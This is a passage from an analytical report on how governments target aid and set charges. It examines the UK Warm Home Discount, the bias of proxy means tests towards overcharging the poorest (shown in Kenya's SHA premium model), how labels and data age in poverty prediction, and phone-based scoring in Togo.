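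These two losses account for almost the whole shortfall. If 1.7 million of the 2.7 million fuel-poor households (63%) claim a benefit, and 70% of those claimants get the rebate, then it reaches 44% of fuel-poor households. This assumes that fuel-poor claimants are as likely as other claimants to get the rebate, which DESNZ did not test. If every claimant received it, recall would be about 63%, a gain of nearly 20 points, compared with the 15 points from removing the cutoff. No change to the model could have produced that gain, because it depends on the steps after selection.

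Some of it would be hard to obtain. People in care homes and many residents of park homes (mobile homes on managed sites) have no account with a supplier, because somebody else buys their electricity. Households that fail to match get a letter asking them to phone the helpline, but not all do.

### What other billpayers pay

DESNZ estimated that the expansion would raise the scheme's annual cost from about £600 million to £1 billion, and the levy on an average household with gas and electricity from £22 to £37. Recipients pay the levy too, so their net gain falls from £128 to £113. The strongest objection to removing the cutoff is that, on DESNZ's figures, roughly two million households in fuel poverty receive nothing, and the expansion still adds about £15 a year to a typical bill for them.

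In a conventional cost-benefit analysis, the scheme has a net cost to society, because most of it is a transfer between households and the rest includes the costs of extra energy use and pollution. Removing the cutoff raises the net cost from £230 million to £410 million. DESNZ also follows Treasury guidance and gives more weight to poorer people's money, so that a pound counts as £5.92 in the poorest tenth of households and 31p in the richest. With these weights, the scheme has a net benefit, which rises from £260 million to £590 million without the cutoff. The economic case for the expansion therefore depends on a judgement about how much more a pound is worth to a poor household.

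Suppliers have collected the levy mainly through standing charges, which do not depend on how much energy a household uses. In December 2025 the government consulted on adding it to the price of each unit of energy instead. Households that use a lot of energy, which tend to be richer, would then pay more, but so could a poor family in an inefficient home.

### The first winter and the decision to continue

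In 2025/26, 5.52 million households received the rebate automatically or through the helpline, according to the UK government. Including an estimate for Scottish households that applied to their suppliers, the total was about 5.7 million. In England and Wales, the number of recipients in the group previously subject to the cutoff doubled, from 2.27 million households to 4.53 million. This suggests the cutoff had excluded about half of the households that met all the other conditions.

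Much of the shortfall from the projected 6.1 million was in Scotland, which had never used the cutoff because it lacked the property data. Scottish suppliers received a larger budget for rebates but had trouble finding enough applicants. DESNZ's *Continuing the Warm Home Discount 2026-2031* (2026) explains that they asked to move the equivalent of about 250,000 rebates into other help, such as energy advice and debt relief. Offering more rebates alone did little to raise recall in Scotland because people had to apply for them.

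DESNZ also updated its estimates with a newer survey. It estimated that in a scheme of 5.9 million rebates, 27% would go to households in fuel poverty, and 45% of all households in fuel poverty would receive one. For households with energy costs above 10% of income, the equivalent figures were 62% and 43%. The levy was about £39. The targeting figures are still projections, because the official statistics count recipients but do not record whether they are in fuel poverty.

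In January 2026 the UK government decided to run the scheme for five more winters, until 2030/31, without the cutoff in England and Wales. The decision is in its consultation response, *Continuing the Warm Home Discount Scheme* (2026). Of the 87 respondents who gave a view on continuing the scheme, 84 were in favour. Many of them wanted to include more people, such as disabled people who do not receive means-tested benefits and families with incomes just above the benefit limits. Others wanted the scheme funded through general taxation instead of energy bills. The government declined to widen eligibility for now because of the cost to other billpayers. It kept the rebate at £150 for the following winter, though some respondents pointed out that this buys about half as much energy as when the scheme began.

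The decision also changed how the budget is set in England and Wales. The government previously fixed a spending target and adjusted eligibility to meet it. It will now estimate each year how many households are eligible and set the levy to match. Fewer poor households will lose the rebate because of a spending limit, but billpayers may pay more if more people claim benefits. The government could still return to a finer form of selection, since it is working on access to better household data and may consider rebates of different sizes.

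An evaluation of the 2022 reform was due to finish in November 2026. Its interim report, the UK government's *Evaluation of the Warm Home Discount scheme 2022-23 to 2023-24* (2026), came out in April and covers two winters when the cutoff was in force. The researchers surveyed 4,014 recipients and interviewed 78 others and ten representatives of energy suppliers. They did not sample households that the cutoff had excluded, so their findings don't show how those households managed without the rebate.

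## Why predicted incomes are too high for the poorest households

Unlike the model behind the Warm Home Discount, which did not use income, most proxy means tests try to predict a household's standard of living. On average, they place the poorest households too high and the richest too low. This error comes from how regression works, so a larger survey would not fix it. Grant programmes with a quota can avoid part of the problem, but Kenya's health insurance scheme cannot, because since October 2024 it has charged informal workers in proportion to the predicted figure.

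### Regression towards the mean

Some of a household's consumption is related to traits in the questionnaire, such as its housing and schooling. The rest depends on things the questionnaire leaves out, such as an illness, a lost harvest or money from a relative abroad. The poorest households tend to have the traits of poor people and also to be worse off than most other people with those traits. The model uses only the traits, so its predictions are usually too high for these households and too low for the richest. Statisticians call this regression towards the mean.

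The size of the effect depends on R-squared. Suppose that actual and predicted consumption, both in logarithms, are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes how they are related. Least squares produces errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions. The variance of actual consumption is therefore the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the errors, and R² is the share that belongs to the predictions:

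variance of predictions = R² × variance of actual consumption

For the same reason, the covariance of predicted and actual consumption equals the variance of the predictions. Dividing it by the variance of actual consumption gives the slope of the line that relates a household's average prediction to what it really consumes. This slope is also R²:

average prediction = mean + R² × (actual consumption − mean)

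With an R² of 0.46, the model's average prediction for a household two standard deviations below the mean is only 0.92 standard deviations below it. If the model's errors are as large as those assumed earlier for the widow, the household lives on about 29% of what a typical household consumes, and the model predicts 57%, almost twice the true figure.

A ministry could easily overlook that its predictions are too high for the poorest households. If it measured the consumption of all households with a given prediction, the average (in logarithms) would match the prediction. The error appears only when analysts group households by their actual consumption, which officials cannot do for applicants because nobody has measured what they consume.

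A poverty line at the 25th percentile of consumption is 0.67 standard deviations below the mean. The predictions are less spread out than actual consumption, with a standard deviation only √0.46, or 0.68, times as large. The line is therefore about 0.99 of the predictions' standard deviations below the mean, and only 16% of households have a prediction that low, although 25% are poor.

A household two standard deviations below the mean is poorer than almost 98% of the population. The average prediction for such households is under the line, but individual predictions vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(0.46 × 0.54), or 0.50. About 31% of them are therefore above the line, and the programme misses those households. It misses two in three households that are one standard deviation below the mean.

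### What a quota can repair

The next table repeats the calculation for a quota of 25% of households and for a better model with an R² of 0.66. The last row is for households two standard deviations below the mean.

| | R² 0.46, absolute cutoff | R² 0.46, quota | R² 0.66, absolute cutoff | R² 0.66, quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households selected | 16% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Exclusion error | 57% | 41% | 40% | 31% |
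| Precision | 67% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Very poor households missed | 31% | 18% | 9% | 5% |

A quota uses only the order of the predictions, so it doesn't matter that they are too close together. With the weaker model, a quota lowers exclusion error from 57% to 41%, about as much as raising R² to 0.66 would with an absolute cutoff, but the programme pays over 50% more grants. An agency with an absolute cutoff could get the same result by raising the cutoff.

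The other 41% comes from the ranking, which a quota does not change. A destitute family in a house with a tap and electricity still ranks behind better-off families in worse houses.

A quota can't help when the prediction sets a charge, because each household's bill depends on the value of its own prediction. Analysts could make the predictions as spread out as actual consumption by dividing each one's distance from the mean by 0.68. The average prediction for the household two standard deviations below the mean would then be 1.36 standard deviations below it instead of 0.92, which is closer but still too high. Stretching the predictions also magnifies the model's errors, raising the mean squared error by 19%.

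To make the predictions right on average at every level of consumption, analysts would have to divide each prediction's distance from the average by 0.46. The mean squared error would then be 17% larger than if they assigned every household the average. With a model this weak, a government can make bills fair on average to the poorest or reasonably accurate overall, but not both.

### Evidence from nine African countries

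*A Poor Means Test?*, by the economists Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle, is the best-known test of how much this matters. It assesses several versions of the method using survey data from nine countries, where true consumption is known. The standard version, a regression that predicts the logarithm of consumption, missed 72% of the poor and selected roughly 44 people for every 100 who were poor.

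Regression towards the mean would lead a model to place too few people below a low poverty line. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a model with an R² of 0.46 selects 64 people for every 100 poor people when the line is at the 25th percentile, and only 29 when it is at the 10th. Real data can depart from this pattern. In Jamaica, Grosh and Baker's model placed too many people below the line for the poorest 10%.

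Other tests have found errors of a similar size. Lighthouse Reports cites a report for the Australian aid agency in which the models classified 44% to 71% of poor households in four countries as not poor. DFAT's *Targeting the Poorest*, a critique written for the same agency, has a chapter on errors built into the regression method.

A government could end poverty by spending only the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line, only if it knew how far below the line each household was. *Reaching Poor People* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2017) discusses the common claim that ending poverty would be cheap. By one estimate, the global poverty gap is roughly what Americans spend on lottery tickets. If governments used predictions like these to distribute that sum, much of it would go to people above the line, and many of those below it would get nothing.

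### Four ways to repair the model

Brown and her co-authors found that methods designed with poverty in mind generally did better than the standard test. One of these, quantile regression, predicts a chosen percentile of consumption instead of the average. If the 20th percentile for households like the widow's is below the poverty line, at least 20% of such households are poor. Selecting every household whose predicted 20th percentile is below the line is therefore the same as selecting every household with at least a 20% chance of being poor. A planner would use this cutoff if they thought wrongly excluding a poor household was four times as bad as wrongly including one that isn't poor.

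With an absolute cutoff, much of the gain from quantile regression comes from selecting more people. On the bell-curve assumptions, with an R² of 0.46 and a cutoff at the 25th percentile of consumption, predicting the 38th percentile of each household's likely consumption instead of the average would select 25% of households and reduce exclusion error from 57% to 41%, as the quota did. The ranking would not change, because every prediction would fall by the same amount. Quantile regression improves the ranking only if consumption varies more among some kinds of household than others. For example, it might vary more among casual labourers than among civil servants.

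A second repair is to give poor households extra weight when fitting the model. For example, each household's weight could be inversely proportional to its consumption, so that one living on $20 a head counts twice as much as one living on $40. If the errors follow a bell curve of the same width for everybody, this too lowers every prediction by the same proportion. With the errors assumed for the widow, her prediction falls by 18%, from $54 to about $44, which is still above the $40 cutoff. In the example with a line at the 25th percentile, the programme would select 31% of households instead of 16%. Exclusion error would fall to 33%, but precision would also fall, from 67% to 54%.

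Analysts can also train a model to classify households as poor or not poor instead of predicting their consumption. This focuses the model on the distinction that matters for a grant, but it discards information, because a destitute household gets the same label as one just below the poverty line. Logistic regression, the usual method for this, was among the better methods in the African benchmark, but only by a small margin.

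Tree ensembles, such as random forests, address the cause more directly because they can raise R². They can pick up patterns that a simple regression misses, such as a tap indicating wealth in a village but not in a city. The World Bank's *How to Harness the Power of Data and Inference* reports that machine learning with new variables reduced inclusion and exclusion errors from around 30% to 24% in Costa Rica and around 38% to 28% in Colombia. It attributes most gains of this kind to the new data and describes the improvement from better algorithms on standard data as modest. It also concludes that measuring more of a household's earnings directly would determine eligibility more accurately than any of these models.

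Quantile regression and extra weights mostly change how many people a programme selects, which an agency could do more simply by moving the cutoff. Substantially improving how households are ranked requires better information about each one.

### How Kenya sets health insurance premiums

Kenya's Social Health Insurance Act of 2023 created the Social Health Authority (SHA) to replace the National Hospital Insurance Fund, which informal workers could join voluntarily for a flat KSh500 a month. Every Kenyan must now register. Employers deduct 2.75% from the pay of salaried workers. Other households answer a questionnaire, a model estimates their income from the answers, and they owe 2.75% of that estimate. The minimum is KSh300 a month, or about $2.30, so every household with a predicted monthly income below about KSh10,900 pays that amount.

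Parliament cut the period for scrutiny from 14 days to three, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026). In July 2024 the High Court struck down parts of the law because the public had had too little say in it, but an appeal court suspended that ruling and the scheme began in October.

The government had published the model's formula in the official gazette that March, but left out the list of traits and the weights. According to The Elephant, Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, said the formula was impossible to understand.

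In May 2026 three news organisations, Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and *The Guardian*, published an investigation based on their own reconstruction of the model. Africa Uncensored's version is *Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, 2026). SHA had ignored a request for information, and complied in November 2025 only after the Ombudsman ordered it to respond. It disclosed the formula, the 43 variables and the 2021 survey of about 17,000 households used to train the model, but not the weights.

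The reporters obtained the survey and estimated the weights themselves. Like SHA, they fitted separate regressions for urban and rural households to predict the logarithm of consumption per head. They used 80% of the households to fit each model and the other 20% to test it. R² was 0.66 in urban areas and 0.46 in rural ones. These values are similar to those in a working paper on the same survey, co-written by someone who had helped to develop SHA's system.

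### What the reconstruction found

The reconstructed model overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and was about right for 16%, but it underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest. The poorest 40% of households are roughly those below Kenya's poverty line, and the model placed 39% of them above it. It also placed more than half of the poorest 25% above the 25th percentile.

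With an R² of 0.46, the bell-curve formulas give exclusion errors of 37% and 57% for these two lines. So the reconstruction made about as many errors as we would expect from any regression that explains this much of the variation. A mistake by the reporters is therefore unlikely to explain the main result. This also suggests that SHA could not have avoided the problem just by fitting the same regression more carefully.

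Under any single line used to define the target group, the poorest households are the least likely to be missed, although their consumption is overestimated by the largest proportion. Lighthouse Reports describes exclusion errors as increasing the poorer households are, but its two percentages use different lines, and a narrower target group is harder to pick out.

Two households in the survey show how this happens. An elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County live in a house of brick and iron sheets, drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals, but they have a covered toilet and a radio, and he completed a year of vocational school. Under the reconstructed model, they would be charged more than 2.5 times what they should pay. A young farmhand in Meru County walks four kilometres to work and eats less than she would like, but she has electricity and wooden walls, and she finished high school.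 Her predicted income is almost twice her real one.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. SHA may have cleaned the data, filled in missing values or adjusted the predictions in ways it didn't disclose. The reporters also tested the model on answers from survey interviews, whereas people registering with SHA fill in a form that determines their bill. Some may hide a fridge or a motorbike, which would reduce the overcharging. SHA said it tries to prevent this by taking values from government databases. The reporters did not compare the model with other ways of setting premiums, so their results show that it overcharges poor households but not that another method would do better.

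### The warning before the launch

SHA had already received a similar assessment from the consultancy IDinsight, which it hired to evaluate the model. In a report completed days before the launch, which the investigation's reporters obtained, IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey included too many middle-income households and too few from the poorest areas, and it predated several economic shocks. Old data can make the errors worse, but regression towards the mean would also affect a model trained on a perfect, current survey.

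Because no newer national survey was available, IDinsight advised SHA to focus on managing the risk and to give people a way to contest their bills. It also proposed a two-step replacement model. Logistic regression would first sort households into low, middle and high incomes, and further models would then place each one in a narrower band. Fixed rules would override some results. For example, a household whose head was retired or not working would go straight into the band for incomes of KSh5,000 to KSh10,000.

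IDinsight estimated that the changes improved predictions for low-income households by 7%. Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the two-step model and tested it on the 2021 survey. The rebuilt model placed 47% of low-income households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the original regression. According to The Elephant, some households that should have paid the minimum of KSh300 would have paid KSh800 or more.

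These results could both be correct. IDinsight had collected new data, while the reporters used the survey on which SHA had trained the original model. A replacement designed for Kenya in 2024 could do worse on households from 2021 and still do better on current ones. But IDinsight did not guarantee an improvement, and said it could not give accuracy figures without current national data. It told the reporters that its contract did not cover continuous improvement of the model. Nobody has established whether SHA ever used the two-step version. The description SHA released in November 2025 was of the original regression.

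### Who should bear the errors

David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design for a consultancy funded by the United States, told the reporters that the government knew it had to choose between adjusting the model to protect poor households, which would undercharge more rich ones, and adjusting it to assess the rich correctly, which would overcharge more poor ones. He said it chose to assess the rich correctly. He argued that a rich person who gets a low bill will never report it, whereas a poor person who gets a high one has a reason to appeal.

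The argument about incentives is sound, but it depends on appeals that poor people can use. To appeal, an applicant has to know that the bill is wrong and prove an income for which no records exist, all before needing treatment. Without the weights, applicants cannot tell which answer raised the bill. Revenue may also have been a motive. One engineer told the reporters that officials had asked whether the model could have "a higher yield so that people contribute more".

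The Elephant reports, citing unnamed sources, that before the launch the World Bank and the International Labour Organization warned that the model would handle irregular earnings poorly, and some staff at the Ministry of Health resisted it.

### The authority's defence

SHA replied publicly in May 2026 with a strong case against the old system. People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after expose* quotes an example in which a person earning KSh1 million a month used to pay KSh1,700, or 0.17%, while an informal worker earning KSh10,000 paid KSh500, or 5%. SHA called the single rate of 2.75% an "equalizer".

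If the model predicted income correctly, the worker on KSh10,000 would pay the KSh300 minimum, or 3% of income, and would gain from the reform. But if it predicts more than about KSh18,200, or 1.8 times the worker's real income, the worker pays more than the old flat fee. The model overestimated the incomes of the couple in Murang'a and the farmhand in Meru by more than that.

SHA's main evidence is the figures reported in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026). Of the informal households SHA had assessed, 45% owed between KSh300 and KSh500 a month, 47% owed between KSh501 and KSh850, and only 0.4% owed more than KSh3,500. SHA concluded that the tool protects low-income households.

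The figures show that very high bills, which people complained about on social media, are rare. They don't show whether the bills are right, because SHA did not compare them with household incomes. A model that overestimates low incomes and underestimates high ones would also produce many moderate bills and few large ones. The figures also imply that more than half of the assessed households owe more than the old flat fee.

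SHA also pointed out that other countries use proxy means tests. Radio Generation's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* names Colombia and Indonesia as examples, which use the method to identify people for social support. Agencies running such programmes can rank households and adjust the cutoff. Kenya applies a percentage to the predicted income, so it lacks this protection against predictions that are too high for the poorest.

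### Priced out instead of refused

In Kenya, a household whose score is too high gets a bill it may be unable to pay instead of a refusal. A community health volunteer in Nairobi told the reporters that most of the people she registers owe KSh650 a month, the amount for a predicted household income of about KSh23,600. The bill can be 10% or more of real income for clients below the poverty line, and is closer to 20% for those who cannot afford enough food.

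Peris Nduta, who washes clothes near Nairobi's Dandora dump, had not registered before she broke her leg. The hospital told her she needed to pay KSh7,800 before an operation, because the rules required informal workers to pay a full year's premiums, at KSh650 a month, all at once. Friends raised less than half of it. She had the operation a week later, but has not been able to afford further premiums or aftercare. The government later let informal workers pay monthly as a temporary measure, as Mwanaspoti's *State changes tune on SHA premiums for informal workers* reported.

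Few informal workers pay. According to SHA figures cited in Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), the scheme had 12.6 million principal members from the informal sector and 4.2 million from the formal sector at the end of March 2026, but a total of only 4.78 million active contributors. If every formal worker was paying, only about 600,000 informal workers, or 5%, were. The true share could be higher, because some formal workers may have lapsed. Nation's *The good, the bad and SHA* reports that, of the 25 million people registered at an earlier date, 4.5 million had completed the means test and fewer than one million were paying the premium it set.

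Overestimated incomes cannot explain all of this. Most people in the earlier count had no premium to pay because they had not taken the test. Others may be healthy and unwilling to pay, or may not trust a scheme that owes money to hospitals. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare payment rates among households with similar real incomes but different premiums. No such study appears to exist.

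The scheme can be very valuable to those who do pay. In his state of the nation address in November 2026, President William Ruto described a small-scale farmer who paid KSh840 a month and had a kidney transplant for which the scheme paid KSh966,000. A household that drops out because the model's error inflated its bill loses this protection, which is worth much more than the few hundred shillings it was overcharged.

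The government also promises to pay the premiums of people it classifies as indigent. SHA uses a proxy means test to identify them as well, according to KEMRI-Wellcome's policy brief *Who Is Poor?* (August 2025). As in a grant programme, a household whose income is overestimated is refused the subsidy, and it then has to pay for itself. In interviews for *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (2026), officials and other stakeholders worried that the test would exclude poor people, invite manipulation and overlook how local communities understand poverty. Local judgement has problems too. In an earlier subsidy scheme, counties relied on volunteers and village elders, and politicians influenced who got onto the lists.

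### Developments since the investigation

SHA said in May 2026 that it would keep refining the tool as registration produced more data. More registrations alone will not correct the predictions, because the form records a household's traits but not its consumption. SHA would need a new survey that measures consumption and includes enough poor households. It would still have to decide how far to lower the bills of people with low predictions.

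In July the president said he would abandon a means-tested system of university funding. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that a senator, Boni Khalwale, asked him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance and bring back the old fund. In late November 2026, according to Africa Check, SHA was still using the questionnaire to set premiums at 2.75% of estimated household income, with the same KSh300 minimum.

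## Households that the data miss or misdescribe

Even a model that reproduced its training survey perfectly would repeat any errors in how the survey measured poverty. Its scores also become less accurate as families' circumstances change, and people missing from the data get no score. A better algorithm can do little about these problems, because the information it would need is missing.

### Different labels pick out different households

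Consumption, income, assets and hardship are all sensible measures of poverty, but they don't identify the same people as poor. An Afghan government programme that ran from 2015 to 2018 shows how much they can differ. It gave cash, training and a productive asset to households classed as ultra-poor. Villagers first ranked their neighbours by wealth. Staff then visited the poorest households and accepted those that met at least three of six criteria, such as having no adult man with an income or having school-age children who worked for pay.

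Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022), in *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, tested other ways of finding the same ultra-poor households, which made up 27% of their main sample. Picking the 27% of households with the lowest consumption found 45% of them, and picking the 27% with the fewest assets found 49%. Interviewers had measured consumption directly, so even a proxy means test that predicted it perfectly would have missed more than half of the households the programme was for. The sample came from some of the poorest villages in one province, where most households were poor by national standards, so the measures would probably agree better across a whole country.

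In Sri Lanka, the asset index that Algama and colleagues used as their label identified 17 of the 25 districts with the most consumption poverty. A random choice of 25 from the country's 331 districts would have found about two, so the index is informative. The asset and consumption rankings agreed best for the poorest and least poor districts, but in the middle third, a district's two ranks differed by 28 percentile points on average. The official estimate of consumption poverty was partly modelled from the same census as the asset index, so neither ranking is a fully reliable measure of poverty.

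A family that loses its income may cut its consumption within a month but still own assets it built up over years, such as a refrigerator. Asset labels therefore suit programmes against long-term poverty better than programmes that respond to floods or lockdowns.

A government that chooses to measure consumption must still decide how to compare households of different sizes. The widow in the earlier example lives with three grandchildren on $35 a head, or $140 in total. Suppose a neighbour lives alone on $60. Per head, the widow's household is much poorer. But four people can share a stove and a roof, and some analysts allow for this by dividing total consumption by the square root of household size. By that measure, the widow's household has $70 and the neighbour still has $60, so the neighbour is poorer. Most proxy means tests use consumption per head, and few applicants would guess that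 this choice affects their ranking.

### When the label is wrong for some groups

Label bias is an error in the label that is larger for one group than for another. In *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023) measured its effect with data from an experiment in Tanzania, in which researchers randomly assigned about 4,000 households to eight ways of recording consumption. Some households kept a diary for two weeks. In others, one person recalled the household's consumption over a period of between a week and a year.

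When people recall what their household consumed, they forget some of it, and in a large household they know less about what others eat and buy. Measured by recall, 44% of households were poor, compared with 37% when measured by diary. The gap was 12 percentage points among larger households and 3 among smaller ones. Diaries are generally more accurate, so recall made large households look poorer than they were.

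A model trained on recalled consumption learns this error and scores large families as poorer than they are. For example, a family of eight might consume $44 a head, but if its respondent forgets a tenth of that, the survey records $39.60. A couple that consumes $41 a head and reports it correctly is poorer than the family, but the model learns to rank such couples as better off than such families.

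Dietrich and colleagues trained one model on each kind of label and tested both on the same 300 households, treating the diaries as correct. They did the same in Malawi with labels from different times of year. Interviewers there had spread a survey over twelve months, and 69% of households were poor in the lean season before the harvest, compared with 61% after it. The next table shows their results, recalculated with the definitions of error used here.

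| Training label | Households selected | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, diary | 39% | 36% | 36% |
| Tanzania, recall | 53% | 21% | 42% |
| Malawi, harvest season | 64% | 13% | 18% |
| Malawi, lean season | 76% | 6% | 26% |

The recall and lean-season labels reduced exclusion error because they lowered predicted consumption, which put more households below the fixed poverty line. In Tanzania, the recall model selected 42 more households than the diary model, 18 of them poor. Covering them on a fixed budget would have meant cutting every payment by about a quarter.

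Dietrich and colleagues also estimated how much welfare each model lost compared with perfect targeting, counting money as worth more to poorer households. The recall model lost up to 5 percentage points more than the diary model. The difference was about 8 points for smaller households and less than 3 for larger ones. In Malawi, using training data from a different season changed the decision for 16% of smaller households and 5% of larger ones.

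A quota would remove the part of the loss that comes from selecting too many people, but small households would still rank too low. An ordinary evaluation would not reveal this ranking error. If an agency trains and tests its model on recalled consumption, both sets of data contain the same mistake, so the reported error rate looks normal.

### Misreporting by applicants

Applicants can also give false answers to the questionnaire. Under the sample weights used earlier, the widow would have received the grant if she had denied having an indoor tap.

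The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Indonesia. The government there visits millions of households about every three years to decide who is eligible for cash and health insurance, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies*. For a study by Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards in randomly chosen provinces during the 2015 round, which covered 25 million households. In a separate survey six months later, people in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions than people elsewhere, but the difference then faded. Television sales did not change, nor did the number of SIM cards people reported or actually had. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the test probably did little to change what people buy.

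Some households hid a television, but the effect was temporary and limited to one of the two items. The experiment is weaker evidence about lies that are harder to check or worth more money. Under a quota, a lie that every applicant told would not change who is selected, but if only some applicants lie, they take places from honest households.

### How scores age

Registries often keep the same answers for five to eight years, while people marry, have children, lose jobs and buy motorbikes. In Rwanda, at least one of the traits in the registry changed for 99.9% of households over four years. Malawi's poverty rate changed by 8 percentage points between seasons. Kenya set its first premiums with a survey that was already three years old.

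Aiken and colleagues measured the damage in *Moving targets*, using surveys that returned to the same households several times between 2008 and 2019 in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. They fitted a model on one round, applied it to households' answers from the same round or a later one, and compared the resulting ranking with what those households consumed later still. They fitted each model on three quarters of the households and tested it on the rest, repeating the split 100 times.

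For a programme aimed at the poorest 30%, exclusion and inclusion errors rose by 1.7 percentage points a year, from an initial 37%. In a district with 300 poor households and 300 places, a new test would miss 111 poor households, and a test five years out of date would miss about 136. Errors rise because the registry's information about households becomes outdated ("data decay") and because the weights no longer reflect how traits relate to consumption ("model decay"). Aiken and colleagues found that data decay does about three times as much harm as model decay.

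Their estimates also show what happens if an agency updates only one of the two. With u the age of the registry and v the age of the weights, both in years, the added error in percentage points is about

1.85u + 0.65v − 0.15uv.

After five years without any update, the added error is about 9 points. Collecting new answers but keeping the old weights reduces it to about 3 points, while fitting new weights but keeping the old answers leaves it at about 9. This is likely because the new weights reflect current conditions and the old answers don't. For example, having electricity is a sign of wealth where few homes have it, but indicates much less once most homes are connected. An agency short of money will be tempted to update only the weights, even though this barely reduces the error, because refitting the model costs about $1.3 million in a typical country and visiting every household in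 the registry costs about $31 million.

A better algorithm does little to offset the effect of ageing data. Gradient-boosted trees started with an error about 2 points lower than the standard regression's, but 16 months of ageing would cancel that advantage, and their errors grew slightly faster.

Aiken and colleagues recommend that most programmes update both parts every one to three years. They find that every six to ten years is enough where benefits average less than about $80 a year per registered household, adjusted for local prices, because more frequent surveys would cost more than they saved. Their calculation counts only the money that goes to the wrong people. A government that cared more about the poor households left out would update more often.

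The rate of decline ranges from 0.8 points a year in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda. An earlier study in Burkina Faso found a decline of about 2 points a year, while one in Bolivia found no loss from using three-year-old weights. The average is a reasonable guide for planning, but it poorly predicts the decline in any one country.

Updating doesn't help much after a sudden shock. A drought or a lockdown can halve a family's consumption in weeks without changing its roof, schooling or furniture. Researchers at the World Bank found that all types of model fail in this situation because their inputs haven't changed. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years*, which draws on an international contest in estimating poverty, warns that the model that does best on data from one year may be wrong about another.

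### People who are in no database

A household outside the registry cannot be selected, however poor it is. The typical social registry covers about 21% of a country's population. In the mid-2010s, Argentina's covered 99% and Ghana's 5%, according to figures collected by Aiken and colleagues. Some unregistered households are too well off to need an entry, but others live where no enumerator went or set up home after the last visit. Household surveys also leave out people who don't live in a household, such as those who sleep on the street, so they are missing from both the training and test data. Most published error rates are calculated as if every household had a score, so they understate how many poor people a programme misses.

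Some governments have no usable registry. Only about half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the decade before the COVID-19 pandemic. When the pandemic stopped people from working, officials in several of these countries looked for existing data and found that mobile phone companies had it.

### How a phone-based score works

Phone companies record the time and length of each call or text, the other number involved and the mast that carried it. They also record how much credit people buy and, in some countries, their mobile-money payments. The records do not include what anyone said. Software condenses the records into hundreds of statistics for each subscriber, such as the number of different contacts, the distance travelled between masts and the average top-up. The Afghan study used 797 of these statistics, and a later study in Bangladesh used 1,578.

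None of these statistics measures poverty, so researchers still need labels. They interview a sample of subscribers about their consumption or possessions, match the answers to the phone records, and train a model to predict the answers from the records. The model is usually an ensemble of decision trees, which can combine many weak signals. It then scores every subscriber, including the great majority who were not interviewed. This method is a proxy means test that uses phone habits instead of roofs and taps, so everything above about labels also applies to it.

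The great advantage of phone data is speed. A team can train a model in a few weeks without visiting each home, while building a registry takes months or years. But the patterns a model learns are local. *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data* (Blumenstock, 2018) found that a method developed in Rwanda also worked in Afghanistan after retraining there, but a model trained in one country could not be used in the other.

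### Novissi in Togo

Togo's government launched Novissi, a cash-aid programme, in April 2020. People applied by phone and received about $10 every two weeks through mobile money. At first the programme served informal workers in and around the capital, whom officials identified by the occupations listed in the voter register. Later that year the government and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, extended it to rural areas. They chose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons using satellite-based estimates of wealth, whose errors differ between urban and rural areas. They had money for 29% of people in those cantons and used phone scores to choose the recipients.

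Aiken and colleagues, who built the scores, compared them with the other methods available to the government. The next table gives the exclusion error of each method. The rural test used a telephone survey of 8,915 subscribers. The national simulation used an earlier in-person survey of 4,171 households with matching phone records.

| Method | Rural Novissi | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
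| Informal workers (Novissi's first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Phone scores | 53% | 50% |
| Proxy means test | – | 37% |

In rural Togo, phone scores missed fewer poor people than anything else the government could have used at the time. The rule for informal workers did worse than a lottery at reaching the poor, but it was meant to help people whom the lockdown had put out of work. In the national simulation, giving the money to farm workers, the poorest occupation, did slightly better than the phone scores. A proxy means test would have done much better than either, but Togo had no registry to run one on. The 37% figure also assumes a newly fitted test.

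The rural result depends on the measure of poverty used to train and evaluate the phone model. A telephone interview was too short to measure consumption, so the researchers used a proxy means test instead. That test explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption. Some of the people it classified as poor were not, and the phone scores may have missed poor people whom the test had also missed.

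The 53% also leaves out everyone without a phone, because the survey could reach only subscribers. In 2018 and 2019, half of rural adults owned a phone, and 77% of rural households had at least one. If people without phones were as likely to be poor as those with them, the scores would have identified between 24% and 36% of all poor adults in these cantons, instead of 47%. The lower figure assumes that only owners could take part, and the higher one that anyone could use a relative's phone. Phone ownership had probably grown by the time the programme reached the countryside, which would raise these estimates, but people without phones are also likely to be poorer than average, which would lower them.

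Besides a phone, applicants needed a voter card registered in one of the 100 cantons, which ruled out anyone who had moved there without changing their registration. They also needed a SIM card with recent activity, and 27% of registrations matched no phone record. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of them succeeded, after an average of four attempts.

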